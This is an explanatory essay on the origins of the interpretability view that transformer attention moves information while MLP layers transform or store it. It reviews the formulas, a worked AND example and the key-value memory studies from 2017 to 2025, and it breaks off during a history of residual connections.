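# Origins of the view that attention moves information and MLPs transform it

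## The two kinds of layer, and the separate claims in one sentence

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation and called the MLP a feed-forward network. Transformers now underlie AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

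Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's internal numbers to work out how it arrives at its outputs. They often sum up the transformer in one sentence: attention moves information between positions in the text, and MLPs transform it. The wording varies between papers. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attention routes information and that MLPs "often perform feature transformation and factual knowledge retrieval". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes attention as "shifting information between words" and MLPs as doing "internal processing and abstraction". In *Transformers with Signatures* (2026), attention retrieves and aggregates, and the MLP processes the result through a non-linearity.

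These sentences do not make quite the same claim, because facts, abstraction and non-linearity are different things. Some of what they claim follows from how the parts of the network connect, and some can be known only by examining trained models. Separating the two requires a basic understanding of how the network works.

### Positions and vectors

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries for the English–German model of 2017). Each token occupies one position, and for each position the model keeps a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the 2017 design. This vector initially represents the token and its place in the text. Each layer then changes the numbers, and after the last layer a language model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

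The 512 numbers at each position can be arranged in a table with one column per position and one row per number. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, describes attention as working along the rows, across the sequence, and the MLP as working down a single column.

A block is one attention layer followed by one MLP. Each layer adds its output to its input vector, so earlier information remains unless a later layer cancels it. Vaswani and colleagues used six blocks to process the source sentence and six more to produce the translation, with an extra attention layer in each of the second six to bring in information from the source. Many later language models, called "decoder-only", keep just the half that produces text and use the plain two-layer block. A mask in these models stops each position from using information from later ones. Interpretability researchers usually mean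 a decoder-only model when they refer to a standard transformer.

### The two formulas

An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, eight of them in 2017. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, as a row. A head uses three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value from each vector:

$$q_i = x_iW^Q,\qquad k_j = x_jW^K,\qquad v_j = x_jW^V$$

It scores position $j$ against position $i$ by the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

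$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The head then adds up the values with those weights, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back to full width:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W^O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in the 2017 design. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. In matrix form, the operation is $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The query and key matrices therefore determine how much each position draws from the others, and the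 value and output matrices determine what information is moved. Researchers named these the QK and OV circuits in 2021.

The feed-forward layer has a shorter formula:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands 512 numbers into 2,048. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and the second matrix brings the result back down to 512. Each of the 2,048 numbers in the middle is a neuron. The 2017 text describes the network as acting on each position "separately and identically". It acts separately because $x$ is the vector of one position and the formula has no index for any other. It acts identically because every position goes through the same $W_1$ and $W_2$, although each layer has its own pair. Newer models have changed the inside of this layer. Barez and colleagues mention the gated SwiGLU version in Llama 3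 and the mixture-of-experts version in DeepSeek-V3.

### A worked example with two bits

Suppose position 1 holds a bit $a$, position 2 holds a bit $b$, and the network has to produce "$a$ AND $b$" at position 2. The MLP at position 2 cannot do this alone, whatever its weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, because its input contains $b$ but not $a$.

A head has to bring $a$ over first. Choose its query and key matrices so that position 2 scores position 1 higher than itself by, say, 10. The softmax then puts a weight of $1/(1+e^{-10})$, about 0.99995, on position 1, which we can treat as 1. Let the value and output matrices carry $a$ across unchanged and add it to an unused slot of the vector at position 2. That vector now holds both bits. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer parts, list such a head as the "predecessor" construction.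 One MLP neuron finishes the job by computing $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$:

| $a$ | $b$ | Position 2 before the head | Position 2 after the head | $a+b-1$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $b=0$ | $b=0,\ a=0$ | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $b=1$ | $b=1,\ a=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | $b=0$ | $b=0,\ a=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | $b=1$ | $b=1,\ a=1$ | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU is essential for computing AND, because any function $f$ that only scales, adds and shifts its two inputs satisfies $f(0,0)+f(1,1)=f(0,1)+f(1,0)$, whereas for AND the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

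The same neuron also runs at position 1, since the MLP treats all positions identically. The mask lets the head at position 1 attend only to that position, so the head writes a copy of $a$ next to the original. The neuron then outputs $\text{ReLU}(2a-1)$, which equals $a$ because $a$ is 0 or 1.

In this example, attention moves information and the MLP transforms it, as in the summary. But these weights are hand-picked. The same two formulas allow many other arrangements, and training may produce any of them.

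### Five claims

Spelled out, the summary can mean any or all of the following:

1. Only attention can carry information across positions.
2. An MLP acts within one position.
3. A head does nothing but move what it reads.
4. The non-linear work happens in the MLPs.
5. Stored knowledge sits in the MLPs.

Writers easily move between these claims. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains in one passage that MLPs cannot move information between positions, and adds that their parameters "seem to be where most of the trained facts and information are stored". Anyone can check the first claim against the formula for an MLP, but the second depends on experiments, which the passage has to cite.

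Claims about a network can have at least four kinds of standing.

A claim is *true by construction* if it follows from the formulas whatever the weights are, so it holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained one.

Other statements record a *choice of description*. Vaswani and colleagues also describe the feed-forward layer as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". A convolution is a filter that slides along the sequence, and here it covers one position at a time. Both descriptions give the same numbers, so no measurement could show either to be wrong, though one may be more convenient.

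Whether an *empirical hypothesis* is true depends on what training produced. *Attention Is All You Need* examined the attention weights of its trained models and reported that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of the sentence. The formulas don't guarantee this behavior.

Lastly, a *research convenience* is a simplification that researchers adopt to make a problem tractable. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mostly studied transformers without MLPs, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", and they called the omission a major weakness of the work. Leaving out a component for convenience provides no evidence about what it does.

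### What follows from the architecture

The two claims about positions are true by construction in a standard transformer. The MLP, layer normalisation (a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range) and the addition of a layer's output to its input all act on each position separately. Attention is the only operation in which the result at position $i$ depends on the vector $x_j$ at another position $j$.

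Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turned this argument into a machine-checked proof because they wanted to know which parts of a prompt can influence a model's output. Using the proof assistant Lean, they derived the property for every stack of masked layers of the usual type whose components are differentiable. They also worked out how a small change at one position passes through a single head to a later position. The change acts through the value, which alters what the head delivers from that position, and through the key, which alters the attention weights and so the mixture of everything the head delivers. Both effects are multiplied by the attention weight on the changed position, so to first order a head with zero weight on a position passes nothing on from it.

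The result is limited to standard transformers because it depends on particular design choices. Turner contrasts layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which computes its averages over the sequence and the batch together. A transformer that used batch normalisation would let positions affect one another outside attention. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence, and Xu and colleagues had to treat them separately.

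A transformer's MLPs are limited to one token because each receives only one position's vector at a time, not because of anything inherent to MLPs. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports an experiment with a small network that has no attention. The researchers joined the 128-number vectors of two tokens end to end and fed all 256 numbers to one MLP. It performed as well as the transformer they compared it with and generalised sooner. The researchers guess that the joined input let the MLP do the routing and the computing in one step.

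### What does not follow

The formula for an attention head supports the claim that only attention can move information, but not the claim that moving information is all attention does. The first claim is easily misread as the second.

An attention head's value and output matrices can be any matrices of the right shape, so the head can flip the sign of what it reads or blend two features into one. It also sums over positions. Yang and colleagues, for example, include a head that spreads its weight evenly over all positions so far. If those positions hold bits, the head outputs the proportion of ones, a number that none of the source positions contained. A head can also attend to its own position, in which case it moves no information between positions.

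The claim that attention moves information holds if "move" covers any linear re-mapping on the way. That is a reasonable way to describe the value-and-output half of a head, but it no longer excludes much. The more interesting, empirical claim is that heads in trained models mostly deliver what they read more or less intact. Turner takes a middle position, noting that attention does some processing across features, but that its capacity for this is limited and the MLP supplies the rest. The sizes support him on capacity, since each head in the 2017 design compresses 512 numbers to 64.

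The claim that non-linear work happens in the MLPs is incomplete, because the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are also non-linear in the input. Attention computes them by multiplying queries with keys and passing the products through an exponential and a division, and none of these steps is linear in the input. The older "additive" attention that Vaswani and colleagues describe goes further, computing each score with a small feed-forward network of its own.

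*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that masked attention heads can do the work of the MLPs, so an ordinary transformer can be converted into one with only attention, though this requires far more heads. The proof establishes what is possible in principle, but not what trained models do. The number of heads required is a reason to expect that trained models leave much of this work to the MLPs, though experiments are needed to determine how much.

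The architecture gives the least support to the claim that stored knowledge sits in the MLPs. Training adjusts every matrix in both kinds of layer, and any of them can hold an association. The architecture does fix how many parameters each layer has. With the 2017 sizes, the matrices of the eight attention heads have about 1.05 million parameters per block and the two MLP matrices have about 2.1 million, so the MLP has two thirds of the total. (The phrase "vast majority" in the tensor-notation introduction is a bit strong for that.) But having more parameters doesn't show that the MLP is where knowledge is stored. One of the models that Elhage and colleagues examined had only attention layers and no MLPs, yet it had learned that after "Israel" and then "K" the next piece of text may be "nes", as in Knesset.

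### Storing and computing

"MLPs transform information" also conflates two accounts of what an MLP does. In the first, the MLP computes a new feature from the features present at a position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) leans toward this account when it describes MLPs as combining the pieces of information that attention has gathered. In the second, the MLP's weights store entries, and an input that matches an entry retrieves the content stored with it. This account developed separately, in papers from 2017 to 2022 that described feed-forward layers as memories.

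The AND neuron fits both. Yang and colleagues show how to build any Boolean function into a single feed-forward layer by listing all possible inputs with their outputs. For two bits that takes four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(1-a-b),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad \text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The four neurons correspond, in order, to the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each outputs 1 for its own input and 0 for the other three. The second matrix lists the answers, $(0,0,0,1)$ for AND or $(0,1,1,0)$ for "exactly one of the two", so changing the function requires changing only that matrix. Together the matrices form a lookup table, whose last row is the neuron from the worked example, with the same weights. That neuron can be described either as adding two bits and applying a threshold or as recognising the stored case 11.

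For larger problems, such as addition, the two accounts lead to different expectations. Yang and colleagues give four neurons that add any two numbers exactly, since $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)+\text{ReLU}(y)-\text{ReLU}(-y)=x+y$. A table of sums for whole numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries and has none for $100+1$. However, editing one entry in the table changes only one answer, while any change to the four neurons disturbs a whole range of sums. So a researcher who believes that an MLP stores facts will expect to find and edit them one at a time, while one who believes that it computes will look for a rule and test it on inputs that weren't in its training data. A trained MLP might well do some of each.

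## 2017 to 2022: feed-forward layers described as memories

The idea that an MLP looks things up is as old as the Transformer. The June 2017 version of *Attention Is All You Need* has an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters". In it, Vaswani and colleagues set the feed-forward formula beside a simple form of attention, leaving out biases and scaling factors:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\text{ReLU}(xW_1)\,W_2 \qquad\qquad A(q,K,V)=\text{softmax}(qK^T)\,V$$

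Both formulas multiply an input vector by one matrix to get scores, turn the scores into weights, and take a weighted sum of the rows of a second matrix. One can therefore call the feed-forward layer a kind of attention, with the columns of $W_1$ as keys and the rows of $W_2$ as values. An ordinary head, however, computes its keys and values from the vectors at the positions it reads, while a feed-forward layer uses trained parameters that stay the same for every input.

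The attention formula therefore moves information only when its keys and values come from other positions. With fixed keys and values, it works on one position at a time, as an MLP does.

The other difference is the non-linearity, as the four-neuron lookup table for AND shows. For the input $a=b=1$, the four scores are −1, 0, 0 and 1. ReLU turns them into the weights 0, 0, 0 and 1, which select a single entry. Softmax turns them into about 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.53, so the table returns 0.53 for "1 AND 1" and, by the same calculation, 0.07 for "0 AND 0". Multiplying every score by 10 raises the first answer to 0.9999. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a softmax layer returns a weighted average of its values even when no key fits well. A ReLU layer can return nothing, or several values at full strength.

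Vaswani and colleagues also tested the swap by replacing each feed-forward layer in their translation model with an attention layer whose keys and values were trained parameters. With 8 heads and 1,536 key-value pairs per head, the new layer had 2,097,152 parameters, as many as the layer it replaced. The model with this layer scored 25.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 25.8 for the original. A second version with 512 pairs per head scored 25.9. (The appendix text gives this version 8 heads and the results table gives it 16, but only 16 makes the parameter counts match.) Training took 16 hours instead of 12. With one score per model, the gaps are too small to rank the three designs. The result shows that a translation model can work without the ReLU feed-forward layer if attention over parameters replaces it, but it doesn't show what the parameters of either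 layer contain.

### From a memory of the text to a memory in the weights

The word "memory" had a different meaning in 2015, when Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues built a network that reads a short story and answers a question about it (*End-To-End Memory Networks*). In one example, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple, and the network has to name the room where the apple is.

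The network turns each sentence $i$ into two vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for output, and turns the question into a vector $u$. It then computes

$$p_i=\text{softmax}(u^T m_i),\qquad o=\sum_i p_i\,c_i,\qquad \text{answer}=\text{softmax}(W(o+u))$$

The network can also search more than once. After each search, or "hop", it adds the output $o$ to $u$ and uses the sum as the next query, so a first hop can find the apple and a second can find Sam. On the task that requires two supporting sentences, a network with one hop got 62% of the answers wrong, compared with 15.6% for a network with two.

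The memory in this design is the story. The matrices that produce the entries $m_i$ and $c_i$ are trained, but the entries change with every input. In a transformer, the counterpart of this memory is the attention layer, whose keys and values also come from the text. Vaswani and colleagues described memory networks as a form of attention.

In 2019 Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, the lead researcher on memory networks, applied the word to the weights. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, started from the same likeness as the 2017 appendix. They took the feed-forward layers' large share of the parameters as a sign that these layers matter about as much as attention. Then they removed them. In their "all-attention" network, each head has $N$ extra key-value pairs that are trained parameters, and they called these pairs persistent vectors. The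 head places them in one list with the keys and values computed from the text and runs a single softmax over the whole list:

$$[k_1,\dots,k_{T+N}] = [\,W_kx_1,\dots,W_kx_T,\;M_k\,],\qquad [v_1,\dots,v_{T+N}] = [\,W_vx_1,\dots,W_vx_T,\;M_v\,]$$

$T$ is the number of positions in the text, and $M_k$ and $M_v$ hold the persistent keys and values. The weights must add up to one across the persistent vectors and the text positions together, so a head that puts 0.7 of its weight on persistent vectors has 0.3 left for the text. The researchers meant the persistent vectors to hold information that is useful for any text, such as general knowledge about the task.

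They tested the network on predicting the next character or word of Wikipedia text. Lower scores are better in every row below. Bits per character is the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and a perplexity of 20 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

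| Test | All-attention network | Transformer for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small (bits per character) | 1.01 with 39M parameters | 1.02 with 39M |
| enwik8, large | 0.98 with 114M | 0.98 with 209M |
| text8, small | 1.11 with 38M | 1.11 with 38M |
| text8, large | 1.08 with 114M | 1.07 with 209M |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 20.6 with 133M | 24.0 with 151M |

The comparison in the first four rows is fair because both networks let each head learn how far back to look. On WikiText-103, the comparison model, Transformer-XL, lacked that feature, so some of the gain may come from the learned span rather than the persistent vectors.

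The variants that did worse are more informative about the division of labour. Without persistent vectors ($N=0$), the network is a transformer with no feed-forward layers, and it performed poorly even though its attention matrices still had 38 million parameters. So something has to take the place of the MLP, at least in a network of this size. The network did best when every head could attend to both the text and the persistent vectors in a single step. It did worse with a separate feed-forward layer that used softmax instead of ReLU. It also did worse when half of the heads were reserved for the text and the other half for the persistent vectors, though this variant left half of its persistent vectors unused and so had fewer parameters.

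The all-attention network performed well without separate MLP layers. Like the 2017 swap, this result doesn't establish that the MLPs in an ordinary transformer work as a memory, because two designs can reach the same score in different ways.

### Looking for the memories in a trained model

Geva, Schuster and colleagues made this objection themselves in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They also asked what feed-forward layers store if they are memories, a question earlier work had left open. The paper, published at a conference in 2021, is the usual reference for the key-value view.

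They set the two formulas side by side again, with the feed-forward matrices renamed $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{FF}(x)=f(xK^T)\,V \qquad\qquad \text{MN}(x)=\text{softmax}(xK^T)\,V$$

MN stands for neural memory, and $f$ is a non-linearity such as ReLU. (The researchers credit the 2015 network for the definition, but the keys and values in it are now parameters and no longer sentences.) If $k_i$ is row $i$ of $K$ and $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V$, the layer's output without its bias is

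$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each pair $(k_i, v_i)$ is a memory cell, and $f(x\cdot k_i)$ is its memory coefficient. A cell is thus a neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights.

The argument so far is algebra that holds for any weights, so it does not imply that the cells have learned anything worth calling a memory.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" conjectures that each key "captures a particular pattern (or set of patterns) in the input sequence", and that the matching value represents the distribution of tokens that follows the pattern. The title presents the layers' role as memories as fact, but the text offers it as a hypothesis and tests it on only one model.

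Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli had trained the model on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia text. It has 16 layers with 4,096 cells each, or 65,536 cells in total, and its vectors have 1,024 numbers each.

#### The keys

The researchers drew 10 keys at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each key, they computed the memory coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training set. "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Each key had one annotator, a graduate student in language processing, who examined the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. The annotator looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of these prefixes and marked each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

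Every key had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. One key in the first layer responded most strongly to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. For a key in layer 5, nearly all of the top prefixes ended in "press", whether the sentence was about pressing a button or about journalists, and a few of them also fitted a second pattern, text about news.

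Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. A larger automatic test on 1,600 keys was consistent with this. The researchers removed one word from each key's top prefixes and measured how much the coefficient changed. Removing the last word changed it more than removing the first, but the effect of removing the last word was smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

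I see two limits to these results, and neither depends on the annotators' judgment. The first is that the 25 prefixes represent only part of a key's activity.

On a typical prefix, 10% to 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer are active, so an average key is active on 10% to 50% of prefixes. In a training set of about 100 million tokens, that is ten million prefixes or more. The annotators read only the 25 prefixes that activated each key most strongly, and the key may respond to much else at weaker activations. They also didn't label the top prefixes for a random direction in the same vector space, which might be similar to one another too.

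The patterns also depend as much on attention as on MLPs. A key can respond to television shows only because earlier attention layers have brought information from the relevant words into its input vector, so the whole network up to that point detects the pattern, with the key as the last step.

#### The values

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value $v_i$ by multiplying it by the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn vectors into word probabilities. The result ranks the whole vocabulary. This method assumes that every layer uses the same vector space as the final layer, an assumption they called naive.

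For each key, they then took the prefix with the highest coefficient and checked whether the next word in the training text was the top-ranked word of the matching value. The agreement rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A word picked at random from the vocabulary of roughly 270,000 would agree 0.0004% of the time.

A ratio of about 9,000 to one is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random picking is an easy baseline to beat. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose, so a value that ranked "the" first would agree with its key about 5% of the time even if the two were unrelated. A stricter baseline would pair each key with the value of another cell, which keeps the word frequencies and removes only the link between a key and its own value.

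In another respect, the test is too strict. Suppose a value stored exactly the right distribution for its pattern, and the most likely word followed the pattern 30% of the time. Because the test looks at only one example, it would count that cell as a failure 70% of the time. If all genuine cells were like this one, a success rate of 3.5% would mean that about 12% of the cells were genuine.

The cells with the most confident values give better evidence of a real link. The researchers took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and compared each with its key's top 50 prefixes. In 46 cases, at least one prefix continued with the predicted word. That is a lenient criterion, but some matches were too strong for word frequency to explain. One value ranked "part" first, and 92% of its key's top prefixes continued with "part", as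 in "owing in large part". For another value, which ranked "line" first, the share was 84%, with examples such as "ship of the line".

The 3.5% can support the claim that some cells in the upper layers connect a kind of context with the word that tends to follow it, but not the general conjecture that every value holds the continuation of its key's pattern. Even in the best layer, more than 96% of the cells failed the test, and in the lower ten layers almost all did. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may use a different vector space. If so, the cells there failed because of how their values were read, and the conjecture remains untested in those layers.

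#### How the cells combine

Geva and colleagues tested whether a feed-forward layer returns a single stored entry, as a memory in the everyday sense does. Using 4,000 prefixes from text that the model had not seen in training, they compared the top word of each layer's total output with the top word of each of its 4,096 values. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of the values' top words for at least about 68% of the prefixes.

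Where at least one cell agreed with the layer, 60% of the predicted words were common ones such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the prefixes were shorter than five tokens. The researchers took this as a sign that single cells may hold very common patterns without needing to be combined. In the remaining cases, the layer summed hundreds of active cells, which is unlike an ordinary lookup. The measurement doesn't show whether this sum is better described as storage, with each cell contributing a little stored information, or as computation, with the prediction produced mainly by combining the cells.

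Each layer also changed the results of earlier layers only slightly. The word ranked first before a feed-forward layer usually stayed first afterwards. When the top word did change, the new one was seldom the word ranked first in the feed-forward layer's own output. More often it was a compromise, ranked first in neither that output nor the earlier prediction. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer might work by veto, lowering the leading word's score so that another could take its place.

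They ended by noting that if a model only looked up values and added them, one would expect a single vector space throughout. Since the space seemed to change from lower to upper layers, they suspected an interplay between feed-forward and attention layers. On that reading, attention also takes part in the transformation, which complicates the view that MLPs do it.

### Values that promote concepts

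Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) returned to the values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They asked whether the words that a value ranks highest have something in common, and no longer required the value to predict one particular next word.

The effect of one cell on the prediction follows from the softmax. Let $x$ be the vector at a position, $e_w$ the output vector for the word $w$, and $m_i$ the coefficient of cell $i$. Adding $m_iv_i$ to $x$ gives

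$$p(w\mid x+m_iv_i)\;\propto\;\exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\cdot\,\exp(e_w\cdot m_iv_i)$$

Each cell multiplies the weight of every word by a factor, which is above one if $e_w\cdot m_iv_i$ is positive and below one if it is negative. The softmax then rescales the weights to sum to one. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ doesn't depend on the input, so each cell has a fixed ranking of words, and the input changes only $m_i$, which scales the cell's effect. This again follows from algebra, provided that vectors in the middle of the network are interpreted by applying its final step to them.

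The experiment covered the same 16-layer model and GPT-2, a 12-layer model from OpenAI with 3,072 cells per layer. The team sampled 10 values per layer, 160 from the first model and 120 from GPT-2, and graduate students searched the top 30 words of each value for patterns shared by at least four words. The top words for one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". This time the team included a control, using random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values.

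| Share of top words that fit a concept | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole output of a layer, without stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Single values were more than twice as readable as random vectors in both models, and the totals understate the gap. In the 16-layer model, annotators could also label a group of words as names, and they found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random vectors. In GPT-2, they marked 24.9% of the real values' words as semantic, against 4% for the random vectors. Annotation took 8.5 minutes per value, and the team thought the annotators had missed concepts that required specialist knowledge.

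The last row covers the layer's whole output, which is what the layer adds to the vector at a position. By this method, that output is no more readable than noise. Concepts appear only after the output is split into cells, and Geva and colleagues concluded that this split is necessary for a fine-grained reading. They also granted that combinations of values might have meanings that a study of single values would miss.

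The 2022 results hold across all layers, including the lower ones, where the 2020 results had shown no agreement between keys and values. But the 2022 annotation covered only the values, so it does not show whether a value that promotes drinks belongs to a key that responds to restaurants or to something unrelated.

#### Promotion or veto

The team also tested how words reach the top of the ranking, which bears on the earlier guess about a veto. For 2,000 held-out examples, they examined the 10 cells with the largest contributions in each layer. They compared cases where the model's final prediction rose to first place and stayed there with cases where the leading word lost its place.

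In a 24-layer GPT-2, the strongest push that a rising word received from a single cell averaged 8.5, and the mean push over the ten cells was 1.3. For a falling word, the strongest push averaged 4.0 and the mean was 0.1. So falling words were hardly pushed down on average, and fell because other words overtook them. The 16-layer model showed the same pattern more weakly, with strongest pushes of 1.2 for rising words and 0.5 for falling words, and means near zero for both.

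In the last few layers, however, some cells pushed the leading word down strongly. Under 2% of the values in each model accounted for these extremes. Some of these values promote rare and unlikely words in the upper layers, and others promote very common words throughout the network. The veto that Geva and colleagues had guessed at in 2020 therefore has some support near the output, where they had looked most closely, but it does not describe the layers in general.

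#### Switching values on by hand

Annotation cannot show whether a value affects the model's output, so the team tested this by intervening. In less than five minutes, they picked 10 GPT-2 values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". They then fixed the values' coefficients at 3 while the model continued prompts known to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the text became somewhat less natural as measured by the model's own predictions. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the toxic share only to 46.9%, and using ten values chosen with an automatic toxicity rater reduced it only to 52.7%.

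This is causal evidence that values steer the output in the direction their top words suggest. It doesn't test the keys, because setting a coefficient by hand bypasses them. The memory claim also requires that a cell activate at the right moment in normal use. Work on "knowledge neurons" and on editing facts in MLPs, which began in the same years, studied this second part of the claim using facts instead of word patterns.

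### The retest of 2025

By 2025 most researchers who wanted readable units inside a language model no longer looked at its neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that such an autoencoder has the same form as a feed-forward layer:

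$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}})\,W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

If the key-value view is right, a model's feed-forward layers already contain a dictionary of features. Only a few studies had checked systematically whether a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder is better. Ye and colleagues compared the two on five models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B, using SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. They treated the memory coefficients as features and the values as the features' vectors.

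Newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 use gated feed-forward layers, in which a cell's coefficient is the product $(xW_G)_i\cdot\text{Swish}(xW_K)_i$, where Swish is a smooth variant of ReLU. The output is still a weighted sum of values, but each cell now has two key vectors instead of one. Its coefficient can also be negative, so the layer can subtract a stored value as well as add it. The description of a key that matches a pattern and retrieves a stored value therefore fits these layers less well than it fit the ReLU model of 2020.

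For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3.1-8B, the results included these:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy, sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Probing accuracy, feed-forward cells | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Probing accuracy, 10 strongest cells only | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Probing accuracy, randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.837 |
| Absorption, sparse autoencoder (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.097 |
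| Absorption, feed-forward cells | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The feed-forward cells came close to the autoencoder on probing accuracy, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect a property such as sentiment from the features. They beat it on absorption, which measures how far a simple concept, such as "starts with S", has split across several features. The two scored in a similar range across all eight SAEBench measures, and human judges found conceptual features about equally easily in both. Both did worse on tests that change the model's behaviour through a feature than on tests that only require telling features apart.

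These figures support Ye and colleagues' argument that the keys and values are a respectable baseline. They are weaker evidence that the cells hold learned memories, because a model with random weights scored 0.798 and 0.837 on probing. The trained cells scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher, and the spread across tests was several times that difference. A good part of the score must come from information in the input that survives any reasonable mixing.

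Ye and colleagues also found that keeping only the 10 strongest cells for each token preserved 16% of the variance in a layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. This agrees with the 2020 finding that hundreds of cells contribute at once, and means that the top few memories for a token account for only a small part of the layer's output.

Their last comparison used transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Most transcoder features had no similar counterpart among the original cells. Ye and colleagues took the cells as the standard and suspected that the transcoder might produce features that the layer does not have. Another possibility is that the layer packs several concepts into each cell, in which case a network that separates them should produce features that match no single cell. Choosing between these explanations requires a further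 assumption about which set of units is the real one.

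## 2020 to 2021: the residual stream described as a shared channel

Geva and colleagues had to assume that all layers use the same vector space to read a value in the middle of the network as a list of words. This assumption is plausible because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The design came from image recognition, where researchers used it to make very deep networks easier to train.

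### From gates to plain addition

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, built layers that mix their input back into their output:

$$y = H(x)\cdot T(x) + x\cdot(1-T(x))$$

$H$ is the layer's ordinary transformation, and $T$ is a learned gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the vector. Where $T$ is close to 0, the number passes through almost unchanged. Ordinary networks became much harder to train as layers were added, while highway networks trained well at 100 layers. In trained 50-layer networks, most of the numbers stayed constant over many layers, and the researchers concluded that the gates serve to "route information". The idea of routing is therefore older than the transformer, but these networks had no positions to move information between, so here it means passing information from one layer to the next.

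*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the ResNet, which drops the gates and computes $y = F(x) + x$. The ResNet still applied a ReLU after each addition, and this altered the running total. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved that ReLU inside $F$. With nothing but addition left on the main path, substituting each layer's formula into the next gives

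$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l)$$

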